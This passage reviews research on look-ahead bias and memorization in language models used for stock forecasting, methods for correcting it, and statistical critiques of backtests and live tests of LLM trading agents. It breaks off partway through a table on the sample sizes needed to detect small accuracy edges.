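*DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports more look-ahead bias. Three of its five authors also wrote the study that tested Llama's familiarity with past price moves. DatedGPT is a set of twelve models, each with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. The team trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text. They sorted pages by the date a program saved them, since a page saved in 2015 cannot report what happened in 2016.

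The test used 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, each for one company on one day. The models classified each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and a regression related their answers to the next day's return. For each year, Yan and colleagues compared the model whose cutoff was the previous year to the 2024 model. They ran the same comparison on ChronoGPT and PIT, a series of 4-billion-parameter models that Kelly and colleagues released in 2026. The first two columns of figures give the change in return, in basis points, for a one-standard-deviation change in the model's answers.

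| Series | Effect, past-only | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe, past-only | Sharpe, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

The paper's main figure is a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for instruction-tuned DatedGPT, with a t-statistic of 10.65. It comes from this regression:

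$$r = a + \beta_1 s_{\text{past}} + \beta_2 (s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{past}}) + \text{error}$$

Here *s* is a model's answer, scored 1, 0 or −1, and *a* again removes company and date averages. A positive β₂ means the later model's answer contains information about returns that the past-only model's answer lacks. Yan and colleagues interpret that information as look-ahead bias.

But β₂ would also be positive if neither model had been trained on text from after the forecasts. When two models make errors on different headlines, combining their answers predicts returns better than using either alone. The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two models' answers. Suppose the later model had forecast no better than the past-only one, with an effect of 28.3 basis points for both. One standard deviation of the later model's answers would still add 28.3 / (1 + 0.56),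 or about 18 basis points, to what the past-only model's answers already predict. In the units of the published premium, that is about 19 of the reported 26.4 basis points, so most of the premium would have appeared without any look-ahead bias. The same reconstruction with the actual effects gives 26.1, close to the reported figure.

The gain from using the 2024 model, 4.7 basis points or about 17%, is a better measure of the bias, but the paper gives no standard error for it. The Sharpe ratio rose by 0.45, but each ratio has a standard error of about 0.3. The effect also rose for the base versions of DatedGPT and PIT, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

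Some of the gain may come from later models understanding text better. The average score on general language tests rises from 39.4 for the 2013 DatedGPT model to 41.8 for the 2024 one. Yan and colleagues doubt that data quality explains the result, because every DatedGPT model had the same amount of training text and PIT's past-only forecasts were stable after 2014. A direct test would be to compare the 2017 and 2018 models' forecasts for 2019. Neither model was trained on text from 2019, so memorized outcomes could not explain any advantage for the 2018 model.

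ChronoGPT showed no significant premium in this test, which seems to support the earlier finding of modest bias, but the test could not have detected memorization in its 2024 model. That model must have given almost every headline the same answer, because its effect could not otherwise be 0.0 with a regression coefficient well above zero.

### Models of returns: later training usually hurt

Chen and colleagues asked the same question about five models that forecast from numbers instead of text. The models came from two families, Chronos and TimesFM, neither related to ChronoBERT. Another team had trained a separate version of each model for each year, using the daily returns of individual companies up to the end of that year. Chen and colleagues gave these versions the monthly returns of the whole US market and used them to forecast its average return over the next one, three, six or twelve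 months.

For a 2010 forecast, the past-only version was trained on text up to the end of 2009. Its squared error was compared with the average for the versions trained on text up to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012. Across five models and four horizons, the past-only version had the lower error in 18 of 20 comparisons. The median difference was 5.9% of the error from forecasting the historical average.

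These 20 comparisons are far from independent, because they cover one market over the same 252 months. For two of the models, the paper plots 24 separate comparisons with confidence intervals calculated in two ways. Both intervals showed the later version doing worse in eight of these comparisons and better in none.

Comparing models from adjacent years helps distinguish the effect of crossing the forecast date from that of ordinary updating. With error measured as a percentage of the historical-average error, adding the last year before the forecast reduced it by 0.72 percentage points on average. Adding the next year, which includes data from after the forecast, increased it by 5.65 points. The DatedGPT study has no such control. In the adjacent-year comparison, however, each yearly model was trained independently, so adding a year meant replacing the whole model, and the comparison cannot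 isolate the effect of the extra year.

The result also depends on the training data. The table shows the median change in accuracy from using later versions, in the same units. A positive number means the later versions did better.

| Training data | US market | 13 other markets |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | −5.94 | −5.19 |
| Companies worldwide | +1.37 | −0.16 |
| Worldwide, plus factor returns | −3.64 | +0.35 |

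Factor returns are the returns of groups of stocks that share a characteristic, such as small size. When trained on worldwide data, the later versions did better in 12 of the 20 US comparisons, so the finding that later training hurts is clear only for models trained on US companies.

### When a revised forecast is better

Changing the training cutoff changes the forecast, and Chen and colleagues derive the condition under which the change helps. Write *e* for the past-only forecast's error (the actual return minus the forecast) and *D* for the later model's revision. The reduction in squared error is

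$$e^2 - (e - D)^2 = 2eD - D^2$$

Suppose the past-only model forecasts a return of 1% and the market returns 2%, so *e* is 1. Two possible revisions, both in the right direction, have opposite effects:

| Later model's forecast | Revision | New error | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | +0.5 | 0.5 | Falls from 1 to 0.25 |
| 4% | +3 | −2 | Rises from 1 to 4 |

A revision makes a forecast more accurate only if it moves the forecast towards the outcome by less than twice the original error. A model that makes large revisions therefore has to predict the direction of the error more reliably than one that makes small revisions.

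Over many forecasts, revisions improve accuracy only if their correlation with the errors, calculated without subtracting the averages, exceeds half the ratio of the typical revision to the typical error. In the US comparisons, revisions were about 27% of the size of the errors, so the correlation had to exceed 0.137, but it was −0.014. The later versions changed the forecasts substantially, but the changes were almost unrelated to the errors.

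The revision from 1% to 4% quadruples the squared error but doesn't change direction accuracy, because the prediction is still "up", which is correct. For the largest TimesFM model, however, adding data from the first year after the forecast date reversed the predicted direction in 27.9% of months. In a simulated portfolio, using the later versions lowered the median risk-adjusted return by 1.77 percentage points a year before costs.

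### Why later training need not raise the score

The three sets of results are compatible because training on later data can affect a forecast in two ways. The data may contain the outcome being forecast, and the model may also learn relationships from them that did not yet hold at the forecast date.

A model can use a remembered answer only if its training data contains the outcome in a form that fits the question. News reports of past price moves do, but the return models had no comparable source, because they learned from companies' daily returns and had to forecast a market's monthly return. They could still learn patterns from later years that were misleading for earlier ones.

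Training on later text can also make a model misread an older headline. A 2015 headline about strong sales of Corona would have been good news for the brewer, but a model trained on text from 2020 could associate the word with closed bars and falling markets. Later training raises the score only if information about later events helps more than such misreadings hurt, and that can differ between models, prompts and periods.

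Model size may matter too. Llama-3.3-70B could recall the direction of many individual price moves, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters has much less capacity to store such details. The bias in a large commercial model could therefore be larger than the small gain in the DatedGPT series.

A backtest of a model trained on later data is also not valid just because the later data failed to improve its results. Chen and colleagues stress that nobody could have made such a model's forecast at the time, even if it scored worse.

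### The price of an early cutoff

Models with early cutoffs are small partly because there is little dated text to train them on. The 1999 versions of ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT had only 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, and He and colleagues trained ChronoBERT on it dozens of times. Training also takes a lot of computing time. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, or about 24,000 for the series, and training must be repeated for each new cutoff. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) identifies this retraining and the heavy curation of the text as the main drawback of the approach.

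A model's cutoff also needs checking, because misdated documents can let later text into the training data. Songrun He and colleagues asked each instruction-tuned version of ChronoGPT to complete a list of US presidents. The models got 67 of 83 right for elections before their cutoffs and none for later ones. This rules out large leaks, but the training data could still include smaller ones, such as an obscure company's later share price.

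Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained NoLBERT, a single model with 109 million parameters, only on text from 1976 to 1995, to keep out older meanings of words as well as newer ones. They checked it with 20 words whose meanings have since shifted, such as "token", which once suggested a token of gratitude and now often means a digital asset. On average, NoLBERT gave the word about 16 times as much probability in a sentence that used the earlier sense as in one that used the newer sense. They applied the model to patents and company profits but did not test it on stock direction.

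Kakhbod and Li recommend small models trained only on past text when the answer isn't in the text, as with share-price reactions, and larger models for tasks such as summarising, where the text supplies the answer. Small models have more difficulty with long documents, but for short headlines the loss of quality can be small. In the test by Yan and colleagues, the past-only DatedGPT models had an effect of 28.3 basis points, compared with 29.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is more than twice as large and was trained on later text.

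### Correcting a large model's output

A cheaper approach keeps the large model and adjusts its output at the time of use. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate word a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, change these scores with the help of two small models. They train one on the material to forget and the other on the material to keep:

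$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{large model} + \alpha\,(\text{keep model} - \text{forget model})$$

Suppose a large model scores "up" at 3 and "down" at 1, which gives "up" a probability of 88%. The forget model, trained on text about the later rise, scores them at 2.5 and 0.5. The keep model, trained without that text, scores both at 1. With α set to 1, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the probability of "up" drops to 50%.

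Merchant and Levy tested the method on 41 company takeovers that Google's Gemma 3 27B had memorized. They asked the model which companies the buyer might consider acquiring, as of the end of the year before the takeover. After the adjustment, the model named the actual target significantly less often. With the version in the formula, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%. A second experiment changed which airline stocks the model chose, but it removed old information in favour of new, the reverse of what a backtest requires. Neither experiment measured forecasts of returns. The method can also fail if the small models expect a different answer format from the large one.

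FinCAD, the method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026), runs a single model twice, once with the financial data for the decision and once with a prompt designed to bring out what the model has memorized about the stock. It then subtracts a multiple of the second set of scores from the first. The correction is stronger on dates when the model seems unusually confident about what happened next.

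Li and colleagues had models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trade the stocks of five very large US companies from 2010 to 2020. The correction lowered the final value of the portfolios by an average of 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Phi-4-14B. Qwen's Nvidia portfolio, which started at $100,000, ended at $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, the correction did not change Phi-4's results and changed Qwen's for only two stocks.

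Removing memory should produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence that memory was the cause. All five stocks made large gains from 2010 to 2020 and the strategy could not sell short, so any interference that kept it out of the market would have lowered its profits. The results for 2025, after the cutoff, don't rule out this explanation, because the correction was switched off on nearly all those dates and its effect when active was barely tested.

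Comparing how the models rank in different periods is a better test. Li and colleagues ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios when trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and compared the rankings for 2010 to 2020 with those for 2025. The average rank correlation rose from 0.779 without the correction to 0.846 with it. Hiding the names lowered it to 0.547, and telling the models to ignore later knowledge lowered it to 0.482. The improvement disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out, and one year of trading gives only a rough ranking. The models received summaries of past prices instead of news, so the result may not apply to headlines.

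Researchers could test these corrections directly by applying one to the 2024 DatedGPT model and checking whether its forecasts for 2015 move closer to those of the 2014 model, which was not trained on later text. Merchant and Levy made a similar comparison on a general benchmark of news articles, using a model retrained without the unwanted text as the standard. Their method came at least as close to that standard as earlier methods did. Neither they nor Li and colleagues have made this comparison for stock returns.

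## Language-model trading strategies tested over twenty years

A backtest is still unfair if the researchers chose its stocks or dates with hindsight, even when the model has no memory of later events. The FinCAD test, for example, traded the stocks of five companies that had already become some of the largest in the United States. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how much such choices matter. They re-tested two published strategies in FINSABER, a backtesting framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. On this wider set of stocks, both strategies had lower Sharpe ratios than buying and holding the same stocks.

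### Short tests on few stocks

Li and colleagues list nine earlier trading systems built on language models. Two have no stated test period. The other seven had these tests:

| System | Length of test | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents | 3 months | 3 |
| FinMem | 6 months | 5 |
| FinAgent | 6 months | 6 |
| FinCon | 8 months | 8 |
| TradExpert | 1 year | 30 |
| MarketSenseAI | 15 months | 100 |
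| MarketSenseAI 2.0 | 2 years | 100 |

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers, including some of the same ones. Of the ten that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. Some design choices also depended on the test period. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting based on the return it earned in the test. FinCon's developers considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, a total nobody could have known when the test began.

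Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found that 48 of 80 studies report how they chose stocks or handled failed companies. Xu and colleagues, however, found no backtest in their sample that reconstructed which stocks were available at each date or accounted for companies that had left the market.

### The original six months

The re-test covers FinMem and FinAgent, whose code is public. Each day, each program gives a language model news, prices and notes on earlier events, and the model outputs buy, sell or hold. FinAgent also supplies price charts. Li and colleagues did not allow short selling, so "sell" meant moving into cash, and they charged a broker's standard commission.

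The first test covered four stocks over the period FinMem's developers had used, 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. The table gives total returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

| Strategy | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | −20.5% (−0.34) | 43.1% (1.33) | −13.3% (−0.46) | 21.2% (0.97) | 7.6% |
| FinMem, as published | 61.8% (2.68) | 36.4% (2.02) | 4.9% (0.23) | 23.3% (1.44) | 31.6% |
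| FinMem, GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% (0.93) | 32.5% (1.70) | 2.8% (0.30) | −7.1% (−0.55) | 12.0% |
| FinMem, GPT-4o | 5.3% (0.40) | 16.2% (0.90) | −20.1% (−0.97) | 12.8% (0.79) | 3.6% |
| FinAgent, GPT-4o-mini | 29.1% (1.39) | 7.5% (0.49) | 11.8% (0.88) | 7.4% (0.58) | 13.9% |
| FinAgent, GPT-4o | 27.4% (1.20) | 25.7% (1.17) | 4.3% (0.33) | 4.8% (0.36) | 15.5% |

Neither re-run of FinMem came close to its published average, but three of the four re-run versions beat buy-and-hold. ARIMA, a statistical formula that forecasts from past prices alone, beat all four, with an average of 19.7%.

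All four versions trailed buy-and-hold on Netflix and Microsoft, which rose, and most beat it on Tesla and Amazon, which fell. A strategy that holds cash part of the time tends to produce this pattern without any skill. But holding cash can't explain a 20 to 29% gain on Tesla, which fell by a fifth, so some of those trades were well timed. Half a year is too short to tell whether the timing was luck, because the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.4.

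### Two more months, or a different run

Li and colleagues next compare these results with a period that ends two months later, on 10 June 2023.

| Strategy | Tesla | Netflix | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 2.1% (0.25) | 77.4% (1.59) | 2.2% (0.15) | 32.6% (1.07) |
| FinMem | 34.6% (1.55) | −10.3% (−0.48) | −18.0% (−0.77) | −22.0% (−1.25) |
| FinAgent | 12.0% (0.27) | 61.3% (1.96) | −24.6% (−1.49) | −27.5% (−1.25) |

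FinMem's return on Microsoft fell from a published 23.3% to −22.0%, and Li and colleagues present this drop as evidence that the results of short tests are unstable. But they took the language-model figures in their table from the FinCon paper, which used FinMem and FinAgent as baselines for a new strategy.

The two FinMem results for Microsoft cannot come from one continuous run. Going from a gain of 23.3% in April to a loss of 22.0% in June requires a fall of about 37%, but the largest fall from a peak reported for the longer period is 29.4%. The Netflix figures have the same problem. The change in results therefore reflects both the two extra months and differences between the two teams' runs. It also shows that one published return is a poor guide to the return another team will get.

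### Four successful companies over twenty years

For the long test, Li and colleagues ran the strategies with GPT-4o-mini on the same four stocks from 2004 (or the earliest available date) to the start of 2024. They used two-year windows that moved forward a year at a time and averaged the results.

| Strategy | Tesla, annual return | Tesla, Sharpe | Netflix, annual return | Netflix, Sharpe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
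| Buy-and-hold | 37.8% | 0.63 | 23.9% | 0.62 |
| FinMem | 42.2% | 0.64 | 12.6% | 0.29 |
| FinAgent | 59.8% | 0.55 | 16.8% | −0.51 |

FinAgent had a negative Sharpe ratio on Netflix despite a 16.8% return, probably because the ratio is an average over windows. If a strategy stays almost entirely in cash during one window and earns 1% with a volatility of 1%, while the risk-free rate is 3%, the Sharpe ratio for that window is −2, which can make the average negative.

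Buy-and-hold returned 16.0% a year on Amazon and 11.2% on Microsoft, with Sharpe ratios of 0.55 and 0.46. It beat FinMem by a statistically significant margin on both stocks, but its difference from FinAgent was not significant on either. The language-model strategies had clearly higher returns only on Tesla, where the differences from buy-and-hold were far from statistically significant (p-values of 0.94 and 0.80).

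### Survivorship bias

Anyone choosing stocks today for a test that starts in 2004 is likely to think of companies that did well. Leaving out the companies that failed or declined distorts the results. This distortion is called survivorship bias.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replays three market periods with 56 of today's large US companies. An equal investment in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. No investor could have earned that difference by following the list, because nobody knew in January 2020 which companies would be on it. From January to 11 November 2026, when the list gave little or no advance information, the 56 companies returned 11.4% and the fund returned 12.1%.

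To avoid this bias, Li and colleagues drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each year, including companies that later disappeared from the market. One method picked five stocks at random, and another picked the five with the strongest recent price gains. Over the twenty years, the random method selected 91 different stocks and the other selected 84.

| Strategy | Random, annual return | Random, Sharpe | Recent winners, annual return | Recent winners, Sharpe |
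|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

Buy-and-hold averaged about 22% a year on the four famous stocks, more than three times its return on the random ones, so a strategy could have looked very good simply by holding those four.

FinAgent earned more than buy-and-hold on recent winners, but with a much lower Sharpe ratio. In the third group, stocks chosen for low volatility, buy-and-hold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 and FinAgent had 0.24. Paired tests favoured buy-and-hold over both strategies in all three groups, with p-values from 0.000003 to 0.012. If those tests treat every stock and year as a separate case, the p-values are too small, because stocks share each year's market moves.

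### Rising and falling markets

A strategy that mostly holds shares will make money when the market rises, whether or not it can forecast. Li and colleagues separate the two with a standard regression:

$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta(R_m - R_f) + \text{error}$$

Here *R<sub>s</sub>* is the strategy's return, *R<sub>m</sub>* the market's and *R<sub>f</sub>* the risk-free rate. Beta measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market, and alpha is the average return that market exposure does not explain.

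If the market beats cash by 20% in a year, a program that invests on a random 70% of days has a beta of about 0.7 and beats cash by about 14%. Its alpha is zero, but it looks skilful if a report gives only its return. If the market instead trails cash by 20%, the same program trails cash by about 14% and seems good at controlling risk.

In Li and colleagues' regressions, neither strategy had a significant alpha. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6% a year (p = 0.35), and the other three alphas were slightly negative.

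Li and colleagues also compared results in rising and falling years, defined as those in which the S&P 500 gained or lost at least 20%. In rising years, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buy-and-hold, 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In falling years, it was −0.28 for buy-and-hold, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. They conclude that the language-model strategies are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when they fall.

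The second half of that conclusion is based on only one year, 2008. No other year in the test counted as falling by the paper's definition, since the decline in 2022 stopped just short of 20%.

The six newer models Wang tested behaved differently in 2022. All lost less on average than the S&P 500 fund, which fell 18.6%, mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. But holding few shares also made them miss much of the recovery in 2020. They held an average of 69% of their money in shares when prices peaked on 19 February, 14% when the market hit bottom on 23 March, and only 42% at the end of June.

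### What FINSABER leaves open

The models' training data covers most of the twenty years, so the models may have memorized some outcomes. Li and colleagues argue that this could only have helped the language models and so strengthens their negative result. That is not certain, because trading on GPT-3.5's forecasts from news headlines earned more when researchers hid the company names, and training on later data made some models of returns less accurate.

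News timing is another possible source of leakage. FINSABER indexes news by date, which can place an evening headline before that day's close. Wang measured this effect with a rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was matched by date and trades ran from close to close, but lost 0.07% when headlines were replayed at their publication times and trades were made at the next open.

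The results also cover only two designs, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Each strategy traded one stock at a time and could not balance a portfolio. Wang's six models are more recent, though most are small or mid-sized, and they could hold up to ten stocks. None of their 91 runs had a significant alpha after adjustment for the market and three investment styles. The annual alpha from a run of about a year has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points, so only a very large alpha would be significant in a single run. The average alpha over all 91 runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

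### Look-Ahead-Bench: one pair of six-month periods

In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) tried to measure directly how memory affects trading. Language models managed a portfolio of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla from April to September 2021, which was within the standard models' training period, and again from July to December 2024. Buy-and-hold returned about 25% in both periods. The table gives each strategy's return minus that of buy-and-hold, in percentage points.

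| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

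Benhenda attributes the drop in the first three rows to the models no longer being able to rely on memorized data. The commercial Pitinf models have an effective cutoff of January 2020, before either period, and their results did not decline.

The simple rules use no information about the future, yet their relative returns changed by between −10.8 and +9.9 points from one period to the other. Even when two periods have the same overall return, different choices among five stocks can do best in each. The language models' relative returns fell by more than any of these changes, so memory is a plausible explanation, but each period includes only six monthly decisions. The three models may also have favoured the same stocks, in which case their results amount to little more than one result.

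The 2021 comparison between standard and Pitinf models is more useful because both were tested on the same market. The standard models did at least 7.8 points better, as expected if they remembered the period, although the models also differ in other ways. DeepSeek's stated training cutoff of July 2024 reaches the second period, so its test there was not entirely out of sample.

Benhenda also claims that larger standard models decline more after the cutoff. The results for the two Llama models contradict this, since the larger one declined less and did better in 2024. Benhenda recommends that future tests use at least four periods and 20 to 30 stocks.

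### Live tests of 2025 and 2026

A live test avoids both memory and hindsight in the choice of dates, because the outcomes do not yet exist. So far, most have been short:

- In DeepFund, one of nine models made money over 24 trading days while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).
- Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, had 21 models trade 15 US stocks for 50 days. All made money, between 1.8% and 6.3%, but the results include no buy-and-hold return for comparison.
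- *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) reports a 13.5% gain on Tesla between 11 May and 26 June 2026, while the stock fell 14.7%.
- Steward, a system by Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, gained 5.0% in a simulated brokerage account from April to September 2026, against 12.4% for the S&P 500 fund.

| Test | Trading days | Highest Sharpe ratio reported | Approximate standard error |
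|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | 24 | – | 3.2 |
| Fin-Analyst, Tesla | 33 | 4.10 | 2.8 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 | 2.64 | 2.2 |
| Steward | 102 | 1.39 | 1.6 |

None of these Sharpe ratios is two standard errors above zero, even before adjusting for selection. The 2.64 is the best of 21, and Fin-Analyst finished first among the agents trading Tesla. A rule-based system from Fin-Analyst's developers ranked 13th on Bitcoin, and the developers warn against drawing conclusions from any single snapshot.

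More trades do not solve the problem if they are made on the same days. Steward completed 438 purchases and sales, but it opened new positions only in the morning, so it chose them on at most 102 separate occasions. Its 38 forecasts of the next day's market direction were 37% correct, while always predicting a rise would have been 54% correct. Random guessing would score 37% or lower about 7% of the time.

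Whether Steward outperformed depends on how its market exposure is measured. Steward returned 5.0% with an average of 56% of its money invested, while a portfolio with 56% in the S&P 500 fund would have returned 7.5%. But Steward's holdings moved little with the market, giving it a beta of only 0.16, and a portfolio with that beta would have returned 3.2%. Feng and colleagues say that 102 days are too few to estimate alpha.

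*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result, with an account that gained 34.5% from March to August 2026 against 14.4% for the S&P 500 fund. However, that account ran on fixed fallback rules, and the researchers tested versions with language models only afterwards, on past data. The account's maximum fall was also larger than the fund's.

Testing more agents adds less evidence than it seems to when they all use the same model over the same period. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts trading real money, but all used one model to trade 12 cryptocurrency tokens over the same 21 days.

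Live tests also cannot be repeated, and *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) warns that single runs are unreliable because a model's answers vary between runs. In Wang's replays, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Replays can supply far more decisions than the live tests have so far. The 91 runs contain 9,101 purchases and sales, and 50% of them were successful, meaning that over the next five trading days the stock did better than the S&P 500 fund after a purchase or worse after a sale. Wang also repeated 18 of the runs without headlines. The repeats returned 0.3 points less on average, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher.

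## Newswire text and small edges: what accuracy of 51 to 55% shows

The best general-news model in the audit by Xue and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of about 53% on later articles. An edge that small is hard to distinguish from luck without a long test. *Predicting Returns with Text Data* (Ke, Kelly and Xiu, 2021) tested a word-counting method on sixteen years of newswire articles. The resulting trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 4.21 before costs, which is too high to be due to luck. After costs, the best version had a ratio of 1.05.

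### Word counts from Dow Jones Newswires

The articles run from January 1989 to April 2020, and about 12 million of them concern a single company. Ke and colleagues searched for words that appeared unusually often in articles about companies whose shares were rising or falling at the time. "Undervalue" and "repurchase" were positive, while "shortfall" and "downgrade" were negative. The researchers gave each word a weight and combined the weights into a score for each article. They removed proper nouns to keep the model from just learning which companies had done well.

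The walk-forward test had 17 rounds, with test dates from February 2004 to April 2020. Each round used ten years of articles for training, the next five for choosing the settings, and the year after that for testing. The word weights came only from earlier articles, so there was no pretrained model whose training data could have included the outcomes.

Each morning the strategy bought the 50 stocks with the highest scores, sold short the 50 with the lowest, and held them until the next day's open. The researchers also measured returns over the two days before a trader could act:

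| Return measured | Average return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the news | 0.50% | 5.98 (not tradable) |
| Day of the news | 1.08% | 11.08 (not tradable) |
| Day after the news | 0.32% | 4.21 |

Over the three days, prices moved by 1.90% in the direction of the score, but only about a sixth of that move came after anyone could have traded on the score. The 0.50% move on the day before suggests that many articles repeated information investors already had.

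### Small companies react more slowly

The remaining gain faded within about two trading days. It was larger and lasted longer for small and volatile companies, and for articles that differed from the previous week's coverage of the same company.

| Group | Return on the first day | Days until prices had adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 0.11% | 1 |
| Small companies | 0.46% | 3 |
| Low volatility | 0.17% | 1 |
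| High volatility | 0.47% | 3 |
| Repeated news | 0.22% | 2 |
| Fresh news | 0.36% | 4 |

The Sharpe ratio of 4.21 comes from a portfolio that put the same amount into each stock. When Ke and colleagues weighted the stocks by company size, the average daily return fell from 0.32% to 0.09% and the Sharpe ratio to 1.24.

### What trading costs leave

The strategy replaces about 94% of its holdings every day. Ke and colleagues assumed that trading costs 10 basis points (0.10%) for a large company's shares and 20 for a small company's. They also tested slower versions, which replace only a fixed fraction of the portfolio each day.

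| Share replaced each day, at most | Return before costs | Return after costs | Sharpe before costs | Sharpe after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 bp | 1.8 bp | 1.21 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 11.7 bp | 4.3 bp | 2.23 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 21.5 bp | 6.0 bp | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 29.7 bp | 6.1 bp | 4.34 | 0.89 |

Returns are in basis points (bp) a day. In the fastest version, costs reduced the return by about four fifths. Slower trading lowers the return before costs because the trades are based on older news, but up to a point it saves more in costs than it loses in return.

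The cost estimate is plausible for small companies. Zhang and Zhang used data from one week in October 2025 to estimate the extra cost of trading illiquid shares in an index of about 2,000 small US companies. It was around 0.1% for the median stock and 0.2% on average. In their example, a strategy that earns 0.30% a day gains 113% in a year, but an extra cost of 0.10% a day reduces this to 65%.

Speed may be a bigger problem than the cost estimate. A later study by Chen, Kelly and Xiu replaced the word counts with summaries from language models and reached a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 after similar costs. Commenting on that study in *Discussion*, Sophia Zhengzi Li (2024) asked whether most of the gain comes in the first minute or so of the holding period, when it is hard to trade. The newswire study gives this concern some support. When Ke and colleagues simulated trading as soon as possible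 after each article, the first half hour earned 18 basis points, and later half hours earned steadily less.

### Eighteen months instead of two days

Didisheim and colleagues found a much longer-lasting effect in 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022. They used a language model to turn each article into 4,096 numbers and averaged these for each company and month. They removed the part that 132 company characteristics could predict and traded on the rest, which they call "pure news". The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 before costs, against 1.4 for the best of the 132 strategies based on those characteristics. Delaying the trades by a month halved the return, but the return took at least a year and a half to become statistically insignificant.

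The two results are compatible. The word-count score measures the tone of a single day's news, and the researchers trained it on three-day returns. The monthly strategy uses any content that predicts returns over the next month, and it spreads its money across about 2,200 companies, so even a weak effect on each company shows up in the total.

Removing the predictable part of the news raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.1 to 3.1, mainly by reducing risk. For a fixed amount invested, the average return fell slightly, from 5.3% to 4.8%, while volatility fell by 70%.

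Using a modern language model on old news may introduce look-ahead bias. Didisheim and colleagues repeated the test with ChronoGPT, and the versions trained only on past text did as well as a version trained on text up to 2022 (Sharpe ratios of 1.63 and 1.61). This is good evidence against look-ahead bias in a model of that size, but it does not rule it out in larger models, which can memorise more. Sharpe ratios also rose with model size, up to 4.1 for a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama.

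Holding positions longer also reduces trading costs. The monthly strategy replaces about 75% of its portfolio each month, while the daily one replaces more than that each day. Averaging the news over six months reduced trading further and left the Sharpe ratio before costs near 3.0.

Bryan Kelly, an author of both papers, works for the investment firm AQR Capital Management, which may use similar methods.

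### Could 53% be luck?

Neither paper's main result is a direction accuracy, but the same issues arise for a classifier that is right 53% of the time. To tell it apart from a coin toss, a researcher needs enough test cases. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means that an edge of the assumed size would pass the test four times out of five. For a true accuracy *a*, the number of independent cases required is

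$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84 \times \sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the 5% level and the 0.84 sets the power.

| True accuracy | Independent cases needed | Years at one case per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 78 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 19 |
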